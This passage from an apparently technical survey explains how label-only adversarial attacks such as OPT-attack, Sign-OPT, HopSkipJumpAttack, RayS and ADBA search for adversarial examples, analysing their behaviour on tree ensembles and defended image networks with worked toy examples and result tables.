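The same version adapts the attack to ℓ∞. The largest change to any feature is hard to optimise directly, because a small shift in the search direction can alter which feature has changed most. Cheng and colleagues instead use the sum of the squared amounts by which each feature's change exceeds a permitted limit, which reaches zero once every change is within the limit. In a targeted test on 50 ImageNet images with a limit of 0.15, the attack succeeded on 90%, compared with 50% for an earlier label-only method.

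### LightGBM models for HIGGS and MNIST

The attack doesn't require a neural network, so Cheng and colleagues also ran it on two gradient-boosted tree models trained with Microsoft's LightGBM library. The first, trained on the HIGGS dataset, separates simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background collisions, and has 255 trees of up to 500 leaves each. The second recognises MNIST digits with 100 trees of up to 100 leaves each.

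The MNIST model was 98.09% accurate. For HIGGS, the paper gives an AUC of 0.8457, meaning the model ranks a random Higgs collision above a random background one about 85% of the time.

The table gives the average ℓ2 distance at three points in each attack, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Model | First measurement | Second measurement | Third measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.3458 (4,229) | 0.2179 (11,139) | 0.1704 (29,598) |
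| MNIST | 0.6113 (5,125) | 0.5576 (11,858) | 0.5505 (32,230) |

On an image with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.55 corresponds to changing every pixel by about 0.02, or one pixel by 0.55. The HIGGS distances are measured over different features, so comparing them with the MNIST distances is not very informative.

On HIGGS, the distance halved over the run and was still falling substantially at the end, dropping 22% between the second and third measurements. On MNIST, the last 20,000 or so queries reduced the distance by only 1.3%. This flattening on MNIST could mean that the attack had nearly reached r*, or that most of its searches had settled in local minima.

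Cheng and colleagues did not compute r* for either model, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Kantchelian and colleagues had already published their exact MILP method for tree ensembles in 2016, though it can be very slow on large models. On single decision trees, where r* is easy to compute, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) found that OPT-attack's average ℓ∞ distances were 1.3 to 2 times the exact values.

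The results support the conclusion that boosted trees are vulnerable. Each distance is measured to an actual adversarial example, so the MNIST model's average r* is at most 0.5505. Cheng and colleagues also write that their experiment was the first to uncover this vulnerability, but Kantchelian and colleagues had carried out white-box attacks on tree ensembles two years earlier.

The same attack reached 0.55 on the MNIST trees and 1.01 on the MNIST network, but this does not show that the trees are about half as robust, because 1.01 is only an upper bound on the network's average r*. That average could be below 0.55 if the attack missed closer examples, and only a certified lower bound for the network could rule this out.

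### Is the boundary distance continuous on trees?

OPT-attack depends on g changing gradually as the direction turns. The 2018 paper says that g is "usually continuous". It also plots g for a boosted model with two features and states that g is continuous there, even though the classifier isn't. That may well be true for that model, but it is not true for all boosted-tree models.

Adding a small box to the half-plane example shows why. The original x₀ is still (0, 0), but the label now changes in both the box (2, 3] × (1, 1.5] and the half-plane x₁ > 6. One decision tree with five tests can represent this classifier, using the thresholds 2, 3 and 6 on x₁ and 1 and 1.5 on x₂.

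| Slope of the ray | First adversarial region | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | half-plane | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | half-plane | 6.12 |
| 1/3 | half-plane | 6.32 |
| just above 1/3 | box | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | box | 2.24 |
| just below 0.75 | box | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | half-plane | 7.50 |

A ray with slope 1/3 touches the lower right corner of the box, (3, 1), without entering the box. A slightly steeper ray enters the box near that corner, and g drops from about 6.32 to about 3.16. At slope 0.75 the ray reaches the upper left corner, (2, 1.5), and g jumps from 2.5 to 7.5.

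The toy ensemble from the first section also has a jump in g. From x₀ = (2, 2), a ray with a slope just below 7/3 enters the plus region at distance 7.62, but a slightly steeper ray passes above the region, so g becomes infinite.

Neural networks can also produce jumps like these. If a network has a round adversarial region, g jumps where a ray goes from touching the region's edge to missing it. In both kinds of model, g jumps because the ray misses one region and continues to the next.

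Trees also give g sharp bends where it is continuous. In the two-region example, r* is the distance to the corner (2, 1), √5 or about 2.24, and the ray towards that corner has slope 0.5. As the slope approaches 0.5 from below, g falls at a rate of about 3.6 per unit of slope, and just beyond 0.5 it rises at about 0.9. The gradient does not exist at the minimum and isn't close to zero on either side, so r* would fail the theorem's small-gradient test even if the search had found it.

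Now suppose the search starts at slope 0.2, where g is 6.12. The distance shrinks as the slope falls, so the search turns away from the box and settles at slope 0, where the distance is 6. It has converged to a stationary point, where the gradient is exactly zero, but the distance is about 2.7 times r*.

The random vectors in the gradient estimate are unlikely to turn the search direction far enough to hit the box. With β at 0.005, they typically turn it by about 0.005 radians, but the nearest ray that hits the box is about 0.124 radians away, or 25 standard deviations.

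### When the search crosses the near box without finding it

Starting closer to the box may not solve the problem, because the local distance measurement can miss the box even on a ray that passes through it. Suppose the attack has correctly measured a distance of about 6.32 along the ray with slope 0.33, and then tries slope 0.34. This ray enters the box at about 3.11 and leaves it at about 3.17.

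The local search starts at the previous distance, 6.32, where the point on the new ray is just short of the half-plane and still has the original label. The attack raises the distance by 1%, to 6.38, and the label changes. A binary search between these two distances then returns about 6.34, without any of the queries being near the box.

The error can persist over a whole run. A search that starts at slope 1 begins with a correct distance of 8.49. As it descends, it passes through or steps over the slopes between 0.75 and 1/3, where every ray goes through the box. But each measurement starts just in front of or just inside the half-plane and stops at its edge. The search ends at slope 0 with a distance of 6, as before.

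The local measurement handles a sudden increase in distance better than a sudden decrease. Suppose a search has already found the box, at distance 2.49, and turns from slope 0.74 to 0.76. The point at distance 2.49 in the new direction has the original label, so the attack raises the distance by 1% at a time until it reaches the half-plane at 7.54. This takes 112 increases, but the result is correct, so the line search can reject the turn.

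The distances that the attack measures can therefore vary more smoothly than g itself. As long as the search follows one face of the boundary, these distances change gradually and the attack can estimate a useful gradient, but it may miss a closer region on the same ray.

Repeating the coarse search from time to time would find some of these regions but not all of them, and it would take more queries. The ray at slope 0.34 is inside the box for a distance of only about 0.06. A coarse search with a spacing of 0.1 would query at 3.1, just before the box, and at 3.2, just after it, and get the original label both times. A finer spacing would find this box but could still miss a thinner one.

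### Restarts and BOSH

A natural remedy is to try several starting directions. The 2018 version of OPT-attack suggests pointing the first ray at an example from another class, which guarantees that the coarse search finds a label change. The published version draws 100 random directions, measures g in each and starts from the one with the smallest distance.

In the two-region example, this would almost always work. Rays that hit the box cover an angle of about 18.4 degrees, or 5% of all directions, so the chance that at least one of 100 random directions hits it is about 99.5%. The attack would then start at the box, because it is much closer than the half-plane.

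More features make this much harder. If the near region also required ten other features to rise above certain thresholds, at most one in 1,024 random directions would increase all ten, and a batch of 100 would contain none of these directions about 91% of the time. Even a good batch can lead to a poor choice, because the direction with the smallest initial distance may not have the smallest distance after the search has improved it.

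Some recent work tries to predict which directions are promising. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) proves that g is approximately inversely proportional to the change in the classifier's loss over a small step in the same direction. A direction that raises the loss quickly should therefore reach the boundary sooner. The proof assumes that the class scores are linear functions of the input near x₀. In a tree ensemble, a small step inside a leaf box does not change the loss, so this rule ranks all directions equally.

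*BOSH* (2019) runs several searches and decides along the way which ones deserve more queries. It can be added to an existing attack such as OPT-attack, and works as follows:

1. Choose a pool of starting directions and run the attack from each for a limited number of steps.
2. Compare the distances and drop the worse half of the searches, a method known as successive halving.
3. Use the results so far to propose new starting directions in promising areas, by Bayesian optimisation.
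4. Continue with the surviving and new searches.

Dropping weak searches early is meant to cost fewer queries than running every random start to the end.

*BOSH* mentions gradient-boosted trees as a model type that label-only attacks can target. On a tree model like the two-region example, restarts help only if at least one finds the nearer region.

If a restart finds a closer adversarial example, the earlier distance was above r*, and part of that distance came from the search rather than the robustness of the trees. Even if no restart finds one, r* could still be lower than the distance found, because a larger pool or a better start might reach a region the earlier searches missed.

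## How Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack estimate a direction from labels

OPT-attack uses about 12 queries for each nearby direction it compares. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack, both from 2019, need only one. Sign-OPT keeps the boundary distance g(θ) but tests only whether it rises or falls. HopSkipJumpAttack moves to a point on the decision boundary and estimates which way the boundary faces there, without using g(θ).

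### One query instead of twelve

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, start from a direction θ whose boundary distance the attack has already measured. The attack adds a small random vector εu to θ and queries the point at the old distance along the new direction:

x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + εu) / ‖θ + εu‖

If this point has a different label, the boundary is no further away in the new direction than in the old one, and the test returns −1. If the point still has the original label, the test returns +1, and the attack assumes the boundary is further away in the new direction.

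In the half-plane example from the previous section, x₀ is (0, 0) and the label changes where x₁ > 6. Along the ray with slope 0.2, the distance to the boundary is 6.1188. Tilting the ray upwards by 0.005 and querying at that distance gives a point with x₁ = 5.994, just short of the boundary, so the result is +1. Tilting it downwards by the same amount gives x₁ = 6.006 and a result of −1.

The attack repeats the test with Q random vectors and averages the results:

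ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q

The attack keeps the vectors that raise the distance, reverses those that lower it, and averages them all, so the average ĝ tends to point towards greater distances. It then subtracts a multiple of ĝ from θ, choosing the step size with the same line search as OPT-attack, and measures the new distance with a binary search. Cheng and colleagues set Q to 200. Smaller values made the steps noisier and slowed progress but did not affect the final distance.

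The Sign-OPT paper also tests a more elaborate variant, SVM-OPT, which finds the shortest vector consistent with all Q signs. Training a support vector machine solves the same problem. SVM-OPT performed almost identically to Sign-OPT.

### What the signs leave out

A sign gives equal weight to a vector that barely changes the distance and one that changes it a lot. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* calculates how much accuracy this costs, for a version of Sign-OPT whose Q vectors are at right angles to each other. The expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient of g is

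[(2/π)(Q − 1) + 1] / d

With Q = 200, the formula gives a typical cosine of about 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 0.03 for an ImageNet image (d = 150,528), where 1 would mean a perfect estimate. At 0.03, the estimated direction is more than 88 degrees away from the true one.

These estimates are poor, but measuring the distances exactly would not improve them much. Exact distances along the same 200 vectors would give an expected squared cosine of Q/d, or a cosine of about 0.26 on CIFAR-10. But each exact distance takes 12 queries, so 200 queries cover only about 17 vectors, and the cosine drops to 0.07. Sign-OPT's cosine is nearly three times as large for the same number of queries.

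The convergence theorem in the Sign-OPT paper assumes that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient of bounded length, and that the noise in the gradient estimate is symmetric with a single peak. After T iterations, the expected length of the gradient is then

O(√d/√T + d/√Q)

A longer run shrinks only the first term, so with Q fixed at 200 the theorem doesn't guarantee a gradient close to zero. Halving the second term takes four times as many vectors per step. In practice Q made no difference to the final distance, so the bound is probably pessimistic. Xu and colleagues later proved a convergence rate of (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT, but only when g is smooth and convex. Even for a half-plane, g isn't convex.

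Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT-attack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 209.63 | 83.85 | 23.19 |
| 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | 2.99 |
| 160,000 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 1.21 |

The paper labels these figures as averages, but they look like medians, because where the figure is 2.99, exactly half of the images had an adversarial example within 3.0. Sign-OPT found closer adversarial examples with 30,000 queries than either older attack did with 160,000. Across all their tests, Cheng and colleagues report that it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries.

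### Three moves at the boundary

HopSkipJumpAttack, from Chen and colleagues, starts from an image that already has a suitable label, as the Boundary Attack does. Round t of the ℓ2 version works as follows:

1. Run a binary search along the line from the current image to x₀. Stop close to the boundary, at a point x on the adversarial side.
2. Draw B random vectors u of length 1 and query x + δu for each. Record φ = +1 if the result is adversarial and φ = −1 if it is not.
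3. Compute the average (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b and scale it to length 1.
4. Move from x in this direction by ‖x − x₀‖/√t, and halve the step until the new image is adversarial.

If the boundary is flat near x, φ is +1 for every vector that points towards the adversarial side and −1 for every vector that points away from it. Multiplying each vector by its φ reverses the second group, so all the vectors then point towards the adversarial side. Averaging them tends to cancel the components parallel to the boundary, which leaves a direction perpendicular to it.

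Moving in that direction first takes the image further from x₀, but the next binary search brings it closer than it was before the step. In the half-plane example, suppose x is (6, 1.2), at distance 6.12 from x₀. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 0), so the first step leads to about (12.12, 1.2). The line from there back to x₀ crosses the boundary at (6, 0.59), where the distance is 6.03.

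B starts at 100 and grows in proportion to √t. The attack sets δ to the distance before the latest binary search, divided by d. A larger δ would make the boundary's curvature matter more, while a much smaller one would be too small relative to the gap that the binary search leaves between x and the boundary. The search therefore needs a tight tolerance, d^(−3/2) of the line's length, which takes about 26 queries on ImageNet.

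Even so, x never lies exactly on the boundary, and more than half of the results may be +1. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average result φ̄, which they call a baseline:

1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

Suppose 90 of 100 queries return +1. The baseline is 0.8, so each of the 90 vectors gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other ten gets −1.8. Without the baseline, those 90 vectors would dominate the sum, although they contain little information about where the boundary is. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance once the average result is further from zero than roughly 1/√B.

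### What the proofs assume

The analysis uses the score gap S(x), which is positive for adversarial inputs and zero on the boundary. Chen and colleagues assume that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient is locally Lipschitz, and that the gradient's length on the boundary stays above some positive constant.

The convergence theorem for HopSkipJumpAttack assumes a two-class problem and an attacker who knows the true gradient. If the step size at iteration t is ‖x − x₀‖ · t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, the angle between x − x₀ and the gradient shrinks to zero. In the limit, the line from x₀ meets the boundary at a right angle, so x is a stationary point but not necessarily the nearest adversarial example. The attack itself uses an estimated gradient and q = 1/2, just outside that range, so the theorem supports the design but doesn't guarantee that the attack converges.

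Another theorem covers the estimate. If L is the Lipschitz constant, the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²)

This is one reason for making δ proportional to 1/d. The bound applies to the average over infinitely many vectors, but an estimate from a batch of 100 on ImageNet is about as noisy as Sign-OPT's.

The two attacks gather nearly the same information, and their results are close. In the Sign-OPT paper's comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. HopSkipJumpAttack was ahead after 2,000 queries (44.5 against 48.2, where lower is better) but behind after 10,000 (11.7 against 8.8). In targeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, however, HopSkipJumpAttack was well ahead after 20,000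 queries (12.8 against 20.0).

### Why the Boundary Attack overtook OPT-attack

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with both older attacks on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. These are the median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT-attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
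| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, OPT-attack is well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries and well behind it at 20,000. The paper makes twelve such ℓ2 comparisons across four datasets, and OPT-attack leads in ten of them at 5,000 queries and in none at 20,000. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet in their 2018 OPT-attack paper, with an average distance of 4.71 for OPT-attack after about 127,000 queries and 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000.

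The query budget may be part of the explanation. An OPT-attack step uses at least 240 queries, so a budget of 20,000 allows about 80 steps at most, while the Boundary Attack can make thousands of moves that use few queries each. The 2018 paper's ImageNet results begin at 71,100 queries, so the two papers compare the attacks at different budgets, and which attack performs better could change more than once as the budget grows.

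The papers also use different statistics. A few images on which the random walk stalls would raise the Boundary Attack's average but hardly affect its median.

Chen and colleagues also started every untargeted attack from the original image blended with just enough noise to change its label, whereas OPT-attack normally chooses its own starting direction. Results can clearly differ a lot between set-ups. In the Sign-OPT paper, the Boundary Attack was still at 4.62 after 160,000 queries on a ResNet-50, but Chen and colleagues got it to 2.71 with 20,000. That gap is bigger than most of the gaps between the Boundary Attack and OPT-attack, so neither ranking of the two is very reliable. HopSkipJumpAttack's lead over both is much larger, at least at these budgets.

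The table also shows how loose an upper bound can be. Each distance is an upper bound on r* for its image, so the median r* for these 100 images is at most 0.84. The Boundary Attack alone, stopped at 5,000 queries, would have given a bound 38 times as large for the same network. Even 0.84 is probably too high, because HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

### One face of a tree ensemble

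These theorems don't cover tree ensembles, but the estimates can still work on them because the labels near a single face of the decision boundary look like those near any flat boundary.

In the toy ensemble from the first section, the label is "plus" where x₁ > 5 and 6 < x₂ ≤ 9. From the boundary point (5.33, 6), a short step enters the plus region if it increases x₂, however it changes x₁. The average in HopSkipJumpAttack therefore tends towards (0, 1), the direction of x₂, which is the only feature that affects the label near that point. The boundary is flat there, so curvature causes no error.

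With a batch of 100 vectors, the estimate is closer to that axis when there are fewer features. The expected cosine is about 0.8 for a table with 28 columns and 0.27 for a 784-pixel digit. An attacker who knew that the target was a tree ensemble could instead move half of the features slightly towards x₀ and check whether the original label returned. This would show which half contained the responsible feature, and repeated halving would single out one pixel in 784 with about ten queries. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack don't assume a tree, so they can't use this shortcut.

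A perfect estimate of one face can also move the attack farther from x₀. Suppose HopSkipJumpAttack starts at (7, 8), with x₀ at (2, 2), and every estimate is exact. The first binary search stops at (5.33, 6), at distance 5.21, while the minimum distance r* is 5. The attack then moves straight up to (5.33, 8.60), and the binary search back toward x₀ stops at the other face, at (5, 7.94), at distance 6.66. The next four boundary points are at distances 6.55, 5.33, 6.42 and 5.75, so the first of the six is the closest to x₀.

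HopSkipJumpAttack overshoots because each estimate reflects only one of the two faces that form the corner. It halves a step only if the label reverts to the original class, and never checks whether the distance has fallen. The steps shrink slowly, and one here would still be about 0.5 long after 100 rounds, which need about 67,000 queries for the estimates alone. The published algorithm returns the last point it reaches, so on trees it makes sense to save the closest one. Sign-OPT avoids this overshooting because its line search looks for a step that reduces the distance.

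### Corners where several features must change

At a corner where k features must all pass a threshold, only 1 in 2^k short random steps stays adversarial. With k = 10, most batches of 100 random steps contain none that stay adversarial.

Every result in such a batch is −1, so the baseline is also −1, every weight is zero, and the formula gives no direction. Without the baseline, the formula gives the reversed average of 100 random vectors, which is another random vector.

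Larger batches would eventually work, because the expected direction at the corner points diagonally into the adversarial region. For k = 10, it would take about 10,000 vectors per round to match the accuracy that 100 vectors give on a flat face. A smaller δ doesn't help, since a corner has the same shape at every scale.

The Boundary Attack's 50% rule fails for the same reason. If a short step away from the corner stays in the adversarial region, the opposite step leaves it, and in many directions both steps leave it. The success rate therefore stays below half however short the steps are, so the attack keeps reducing its step size and may appear to have converged.

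How often an attack ends up at a corner depends on the features. With continuous features, a line towards x₀ usually crosses the thresholds one at a time, so a binary search ends on a single face and corners matter mainly late in the run. With yes-or-no features, the line can cross several thresholds at once. Suppose ten such features are 0 in x₀ and 1 in the starting example, every threshold is 0.5, and the label changes only if all ten features exceed it. The line between the two inputs crosses all ten thresholds at its midpoint, so the first binary search ends at the corner or a tiny distance inside it.

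### When the one-query test is wrong

Sign-OPT's −1 result is more reliable than its +1 result. A result of −1 means that the point at the old distance in the new direction is adversarial, so the boundary in that direction can't be further away. A result of +1 shows only that this point has the original label, and the ray may have entered and left an adversarial region before reaching it.

This happens in the two-region example from the previous section when the ray turns from slope 0.33 to 0.34. Like OPT-attack's local measurement, the test queries a point beyond the small box, so it returns +1 even though the distance has fallen.

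Thin regions can make the estimate useless. Suppose x₀ is (0, 0) and the label changes only in the strip 2 < x₁ ≤ 2.001. Along the ray with slope 1, the distance is 2.828. Turning the ray upwards by 0.005 radians leaves the queried point short of the strip, so the test correctly returns +1. Turning it downwards by the same angle reduces the true distance to 2.814, but the queried point has x₁ = 2.010, which is past the strip, so the test wrongly returns +1. If nearly all results are +1, the average of the signed vectors is close to an average of random vectors. A large ensemble can contain strips like this because it has many thresholds, some of them very close together.

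If the label changes several times between the current image and x₀, the binary search in HopSkipJumpAttack finds one of the changes, which may not be the closest to x₀.

### A random forest on black-and-white digits

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on one tree-based model. The model converts each pixel of an MNIST digit to 1 or 0, depending on whether the pixel exceeds a threshold, and then classifies the result with a random forest. The attack could change the original grey values but received only the final label.

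With the threshold at 0.1, the model was 96% accurate on normal digits, and about 96% of the attacks found an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 3 after only 1,000 queries. That distance is very generous, because raising all 784 pixels from 0 to just above 0.1 moves the image by only about 2.8 and makes the forest's input completely white. The forest gives the white image a single label, so that image is an adversarial example for every test digit with a different label. The test images were spread evenly over ten digits, so about 90% of the attacks could have succeeded without any search.

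The version with the threshold at 0.5 is a better test. Turning an image completely white can now take a distance of up to 14, and a distance of 3 is enough to switch only about 36 black pixels. HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Estimating a direction therefore helped a good deal on a model with no gradient and many corners. Chen and colleagues did not compute r* for the forest, so the remaining distance could be due to the forest or to the search. They also note that "gradient direction" would need a different definition for such a model.

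### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks are mostly designed to make better use of the same noisy gradient estimates. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, keeps a second direction m that accumulates earlier steps. It estimates the gradient at (1 − α)θ + αm, a point between θ and m, and then updates both. For this estimate, it finds a direction from the signs of the distance changes along many random vectors, then uses binary searches to measure how fast the distance changes along that direction. In targeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 6.96 after 20,000 queries, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT.

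Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, uses substitute models whose gradients the attacker can compute. A substitute's gradient suggests a direction, called a prior, in which the boundary distance should change quickly. Prior-OPT measures the distance along each prior with a binary search and uses single-query signs only for the random vectors. If it used only the sign for priors too, even a perfect prior in a set of 50 vectors would give an estimate with a cosine of only 0.14.

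A prior is worth including if it matches the true gradient better than a random vector does, which on a CIFAR-10 image requires a cosine similarity of only about 0.014. How much it helps depends on the substitute model. With two substitutes, Prior-OPT reduced the average distance on Inception-v4 from Sign-OPT's 8.79 to 3.12 after 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack. Against a Vision Transformer, a prior from a ResNet-50 increased the distance slightly, from 4.57 to 5.20.

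A targeted attack must first find a direction that reaches the chosen class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the ℓ∞ norm. Its attack searches only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down, an idea from the RayS attack covered in the next section. To choose a direction, it randomly distorts an example of the target class, such as by rotating it or changing its colours, and records whether each pixel of the result is brighter or darker than x₀. It then uses one query to test a single point in that direction. As with Sign-OPT's test, only one outcome is conclusive. Success proves that the direction works, but after a failure the attack may discard a direction that would have worked at another distance.

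With 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.2 per pixel, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 6.1% for Sign-OPT. Its advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack was larger on CIFAR-10, at 81.0% to 51.8% with a limit of 0.03.

| Attack | Query budgets | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT (2025) | 2,000–10,000 untargeted, up to 20,000 targeted | Image networks, including CLIP and adversarially trained models |
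| Prior-OPT (2025) | 1,000–10,000 untargeted, up to 20,000 targeted | Image networks, including adversarially trained models |
| GuidedRay (2026) | 500–5,000 | ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, including adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 |

None of these papers reports a test on trees or any other classifier whose score changes in steps. ARS-OPT and Prior-OPT still rely on g having a useful gradient, so corners and thin regions could make their estimates inaccurate, as they do for Sign-OPT. GuidedRay doesn't estimate a gradient, but its one-query test could still miss a thin region.

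## RayS and neural networks whose gradients are hidden

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate a gradient, whereas Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack use most of their queries to do so. Like OPT-attack, it minimises the distance to the decision boundary, but it measures that distance in ℓ∞ and tries only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore changes by the same amount, and the attack only has to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

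The restriction suits ℓ∞ because this norm measures only the largest change, so changing the other pixels by the same amount does not increase the distance. If the score is close to linear around x₀, the nearest adversarial example lies in one of these directions. Chen and Gu also cite experiments on image networks in which gradient attacks mostly ended up in such a direction even though they were not restricted to one.

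### Flipping blocks of signs

RayS starts with +1 for every pixel and finds the boundary distance r in that direction by binary search. It then repeats three steps:

1. Flip the signs in one block of pixels. The first block is the whole image, and later blocks are halves, quarters and so on, down to single pixels.
2. Query the point at distance r in the new direction. If it has the original label, undo the flip and go on to the next block.
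3. If the label differs, keep the flip and find the new, shorter distance by a binary search between 0 and r.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels, all at 0.5, and the label changes when 3δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ − 2δ₄ exceeds 0.35, where δⱼ is the change to pixel j. Raising all four pixels by r makes this sum r, so the starting distance is 0.35. Flipping the signs of all four changes, or of only the first two, makes the sum negative, and RayS rejects each of these flips after one query. Flipping only the last two signs makes the sum 7r, which cuts the distance to 0.05, the smallest possible.

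In this example, neighbouring pixels need the same sign. RayS begins with large blocks because the gradients of image networks often have this pattern. If the signs alternated from pixel to pixel, RayS would make little progress until its blocks shrank to single pixels.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the search ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, though a better direction may be two or more flips away. The proof also assumes that the one-query check is correct. Like Sign-OPT's test, the check can be wrong if the ray passes through a thin adversarial region before the queried point.

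On an undefended ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. Sign-OPT, which was designed for ℓ2, succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJumpAttack on 19.9%. HopSkipJumpAttack's result looks low, because in its original tests on 100 ImageNet images it found adversarial examples within about 0.063 per pixel of half the images with only 1,000 queries. Part of its gap with RayS may therefore come from how Chen and Gu ran it.

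Chen and Gu tested only neural networks. On trees, restricting each entry of the direction to +1 or −1 can help or hurt. In the toy ensemble, with x₀ at (2, 2), the starting direction (1, 1) reaches the plus region at ℓ∞ distance 4, which equals r*. RayS does worse on the two-region example from the section on OPT-attack, where x₀ is (0, 0) and the label changes in the box (2, 3] × (1, 1.5] and wherever x₁ > 6. The point (2.01, 1.2) is in the box, so r* is 2 in ℓ∞. But RayS has to change both features by the same amount, and the diagonal passes above the box. The best of the four possible directions gives a distance of 6, and more queries would not improve it.

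### Five defended networks

Chen and Gu also attacked five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. One used adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Another used TRADES, a variant that gives up some accuracy on ordinary images for robustness. The other three used newer methods that change how the training examples are made. SENSE, for example, stops altering an image as soon as its label changes.

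The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network still classified correctly under attack, when each pixel could change by at most 0.031. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back within this limit after each one. CW is the same attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and both ran for 100 steps. Square is a score-based attack that recolours random squares and uses no gradient. The hard-label attacks could make up to 40,000 queries per image.

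| Defence | No attack | PGD | CW | Square | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| SENSE | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

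RayS did slightly worse than the gradient attacks on the two older defences, as expected of an attack with less information about the model. On the three newer ones, it left accuracy 10 to 22 points lower than the better gradient attack did. The newer defences therefore look the most robust of the five under PGD but are the least robust under RayS.

Hidden gradients explain only part of the gap between PGD and RayS. On Feature Scattering, replacing PGD's usual loss with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss removed more than half of that gap. On Adversarial Interpolation, Square did no better than the CW attack even though Square needs no gradients, which suggests that the scores themselves were misleading.

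Chen and Gu give a reason this can happen. PGD's usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose that probability is 0.5 at two points. At the first, one wrong class has probability 0.45, and at the second, nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally. The loss is the same at both points, but the label is much closer to changing at the first. RayS avoids the problem because it compares distances to points where the label has already changed.

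*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) supports part of this result. It compared several gradient attacks with a black-box one and found signs of gradient masking in Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation.

Chen and Gu also report the average distance, over all test images, at which RayS found a label change. It was 0.038 for adversarial training, 0.040 for TRADES and about 0.03 for the other three. They treat this average as an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but each measured distance is only an upper bound, and the average depends heavily on the attack. On the same adversarially trained network, it was 0.060 with HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.202 with Sign-OPT.

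### Comparing two directions without measuring either

When a flip passes the one-query check, RayS uses about ten more queries to locate the boundary to within 0.001. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue that this precision is wasted early in a run, when the distance is still far above the permitted limit.

ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the current distance r. If neither changes the label, it keeps the old direction. If only one does, it adopts that one. If both do, it adjusts the distance until only one succeeds.

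Suppose r is 0.4 and the boundary lies at 0.15 in one direction and 0.25 in the other. Queries in both directions succeed at 0.4, but only the first direction's query succeeds at 0.2. After these four queries, ADBA adopts the first direction and sets r to 0.2. It hasn't found the boundary at 0.15, but 0.2 is a valid upper bound on the distance to it.

The expected number of queries per comparison is also four. If the two boundary distances are independent draws from one distribution, and a share a of that distribution lies below the trial distance, exactly one direction succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is highest at a = 1/2, where it equals one half, so the attack needs an average of two trials of two queries each. The ADBA-md variant therefore tries the median of a fitted distribution instead of the midpoint of the interval. In tests, it used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries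 per comparison.

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on six ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each, a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The averages below include only successful attacks.

| Network | RayS success | RayS queries | ADBA-md success | ADBA-md queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100% | 470 | 100% | 198 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8% | 1,244 | 99.3% | 686 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.8% | 672 | 99.7% | 418 |
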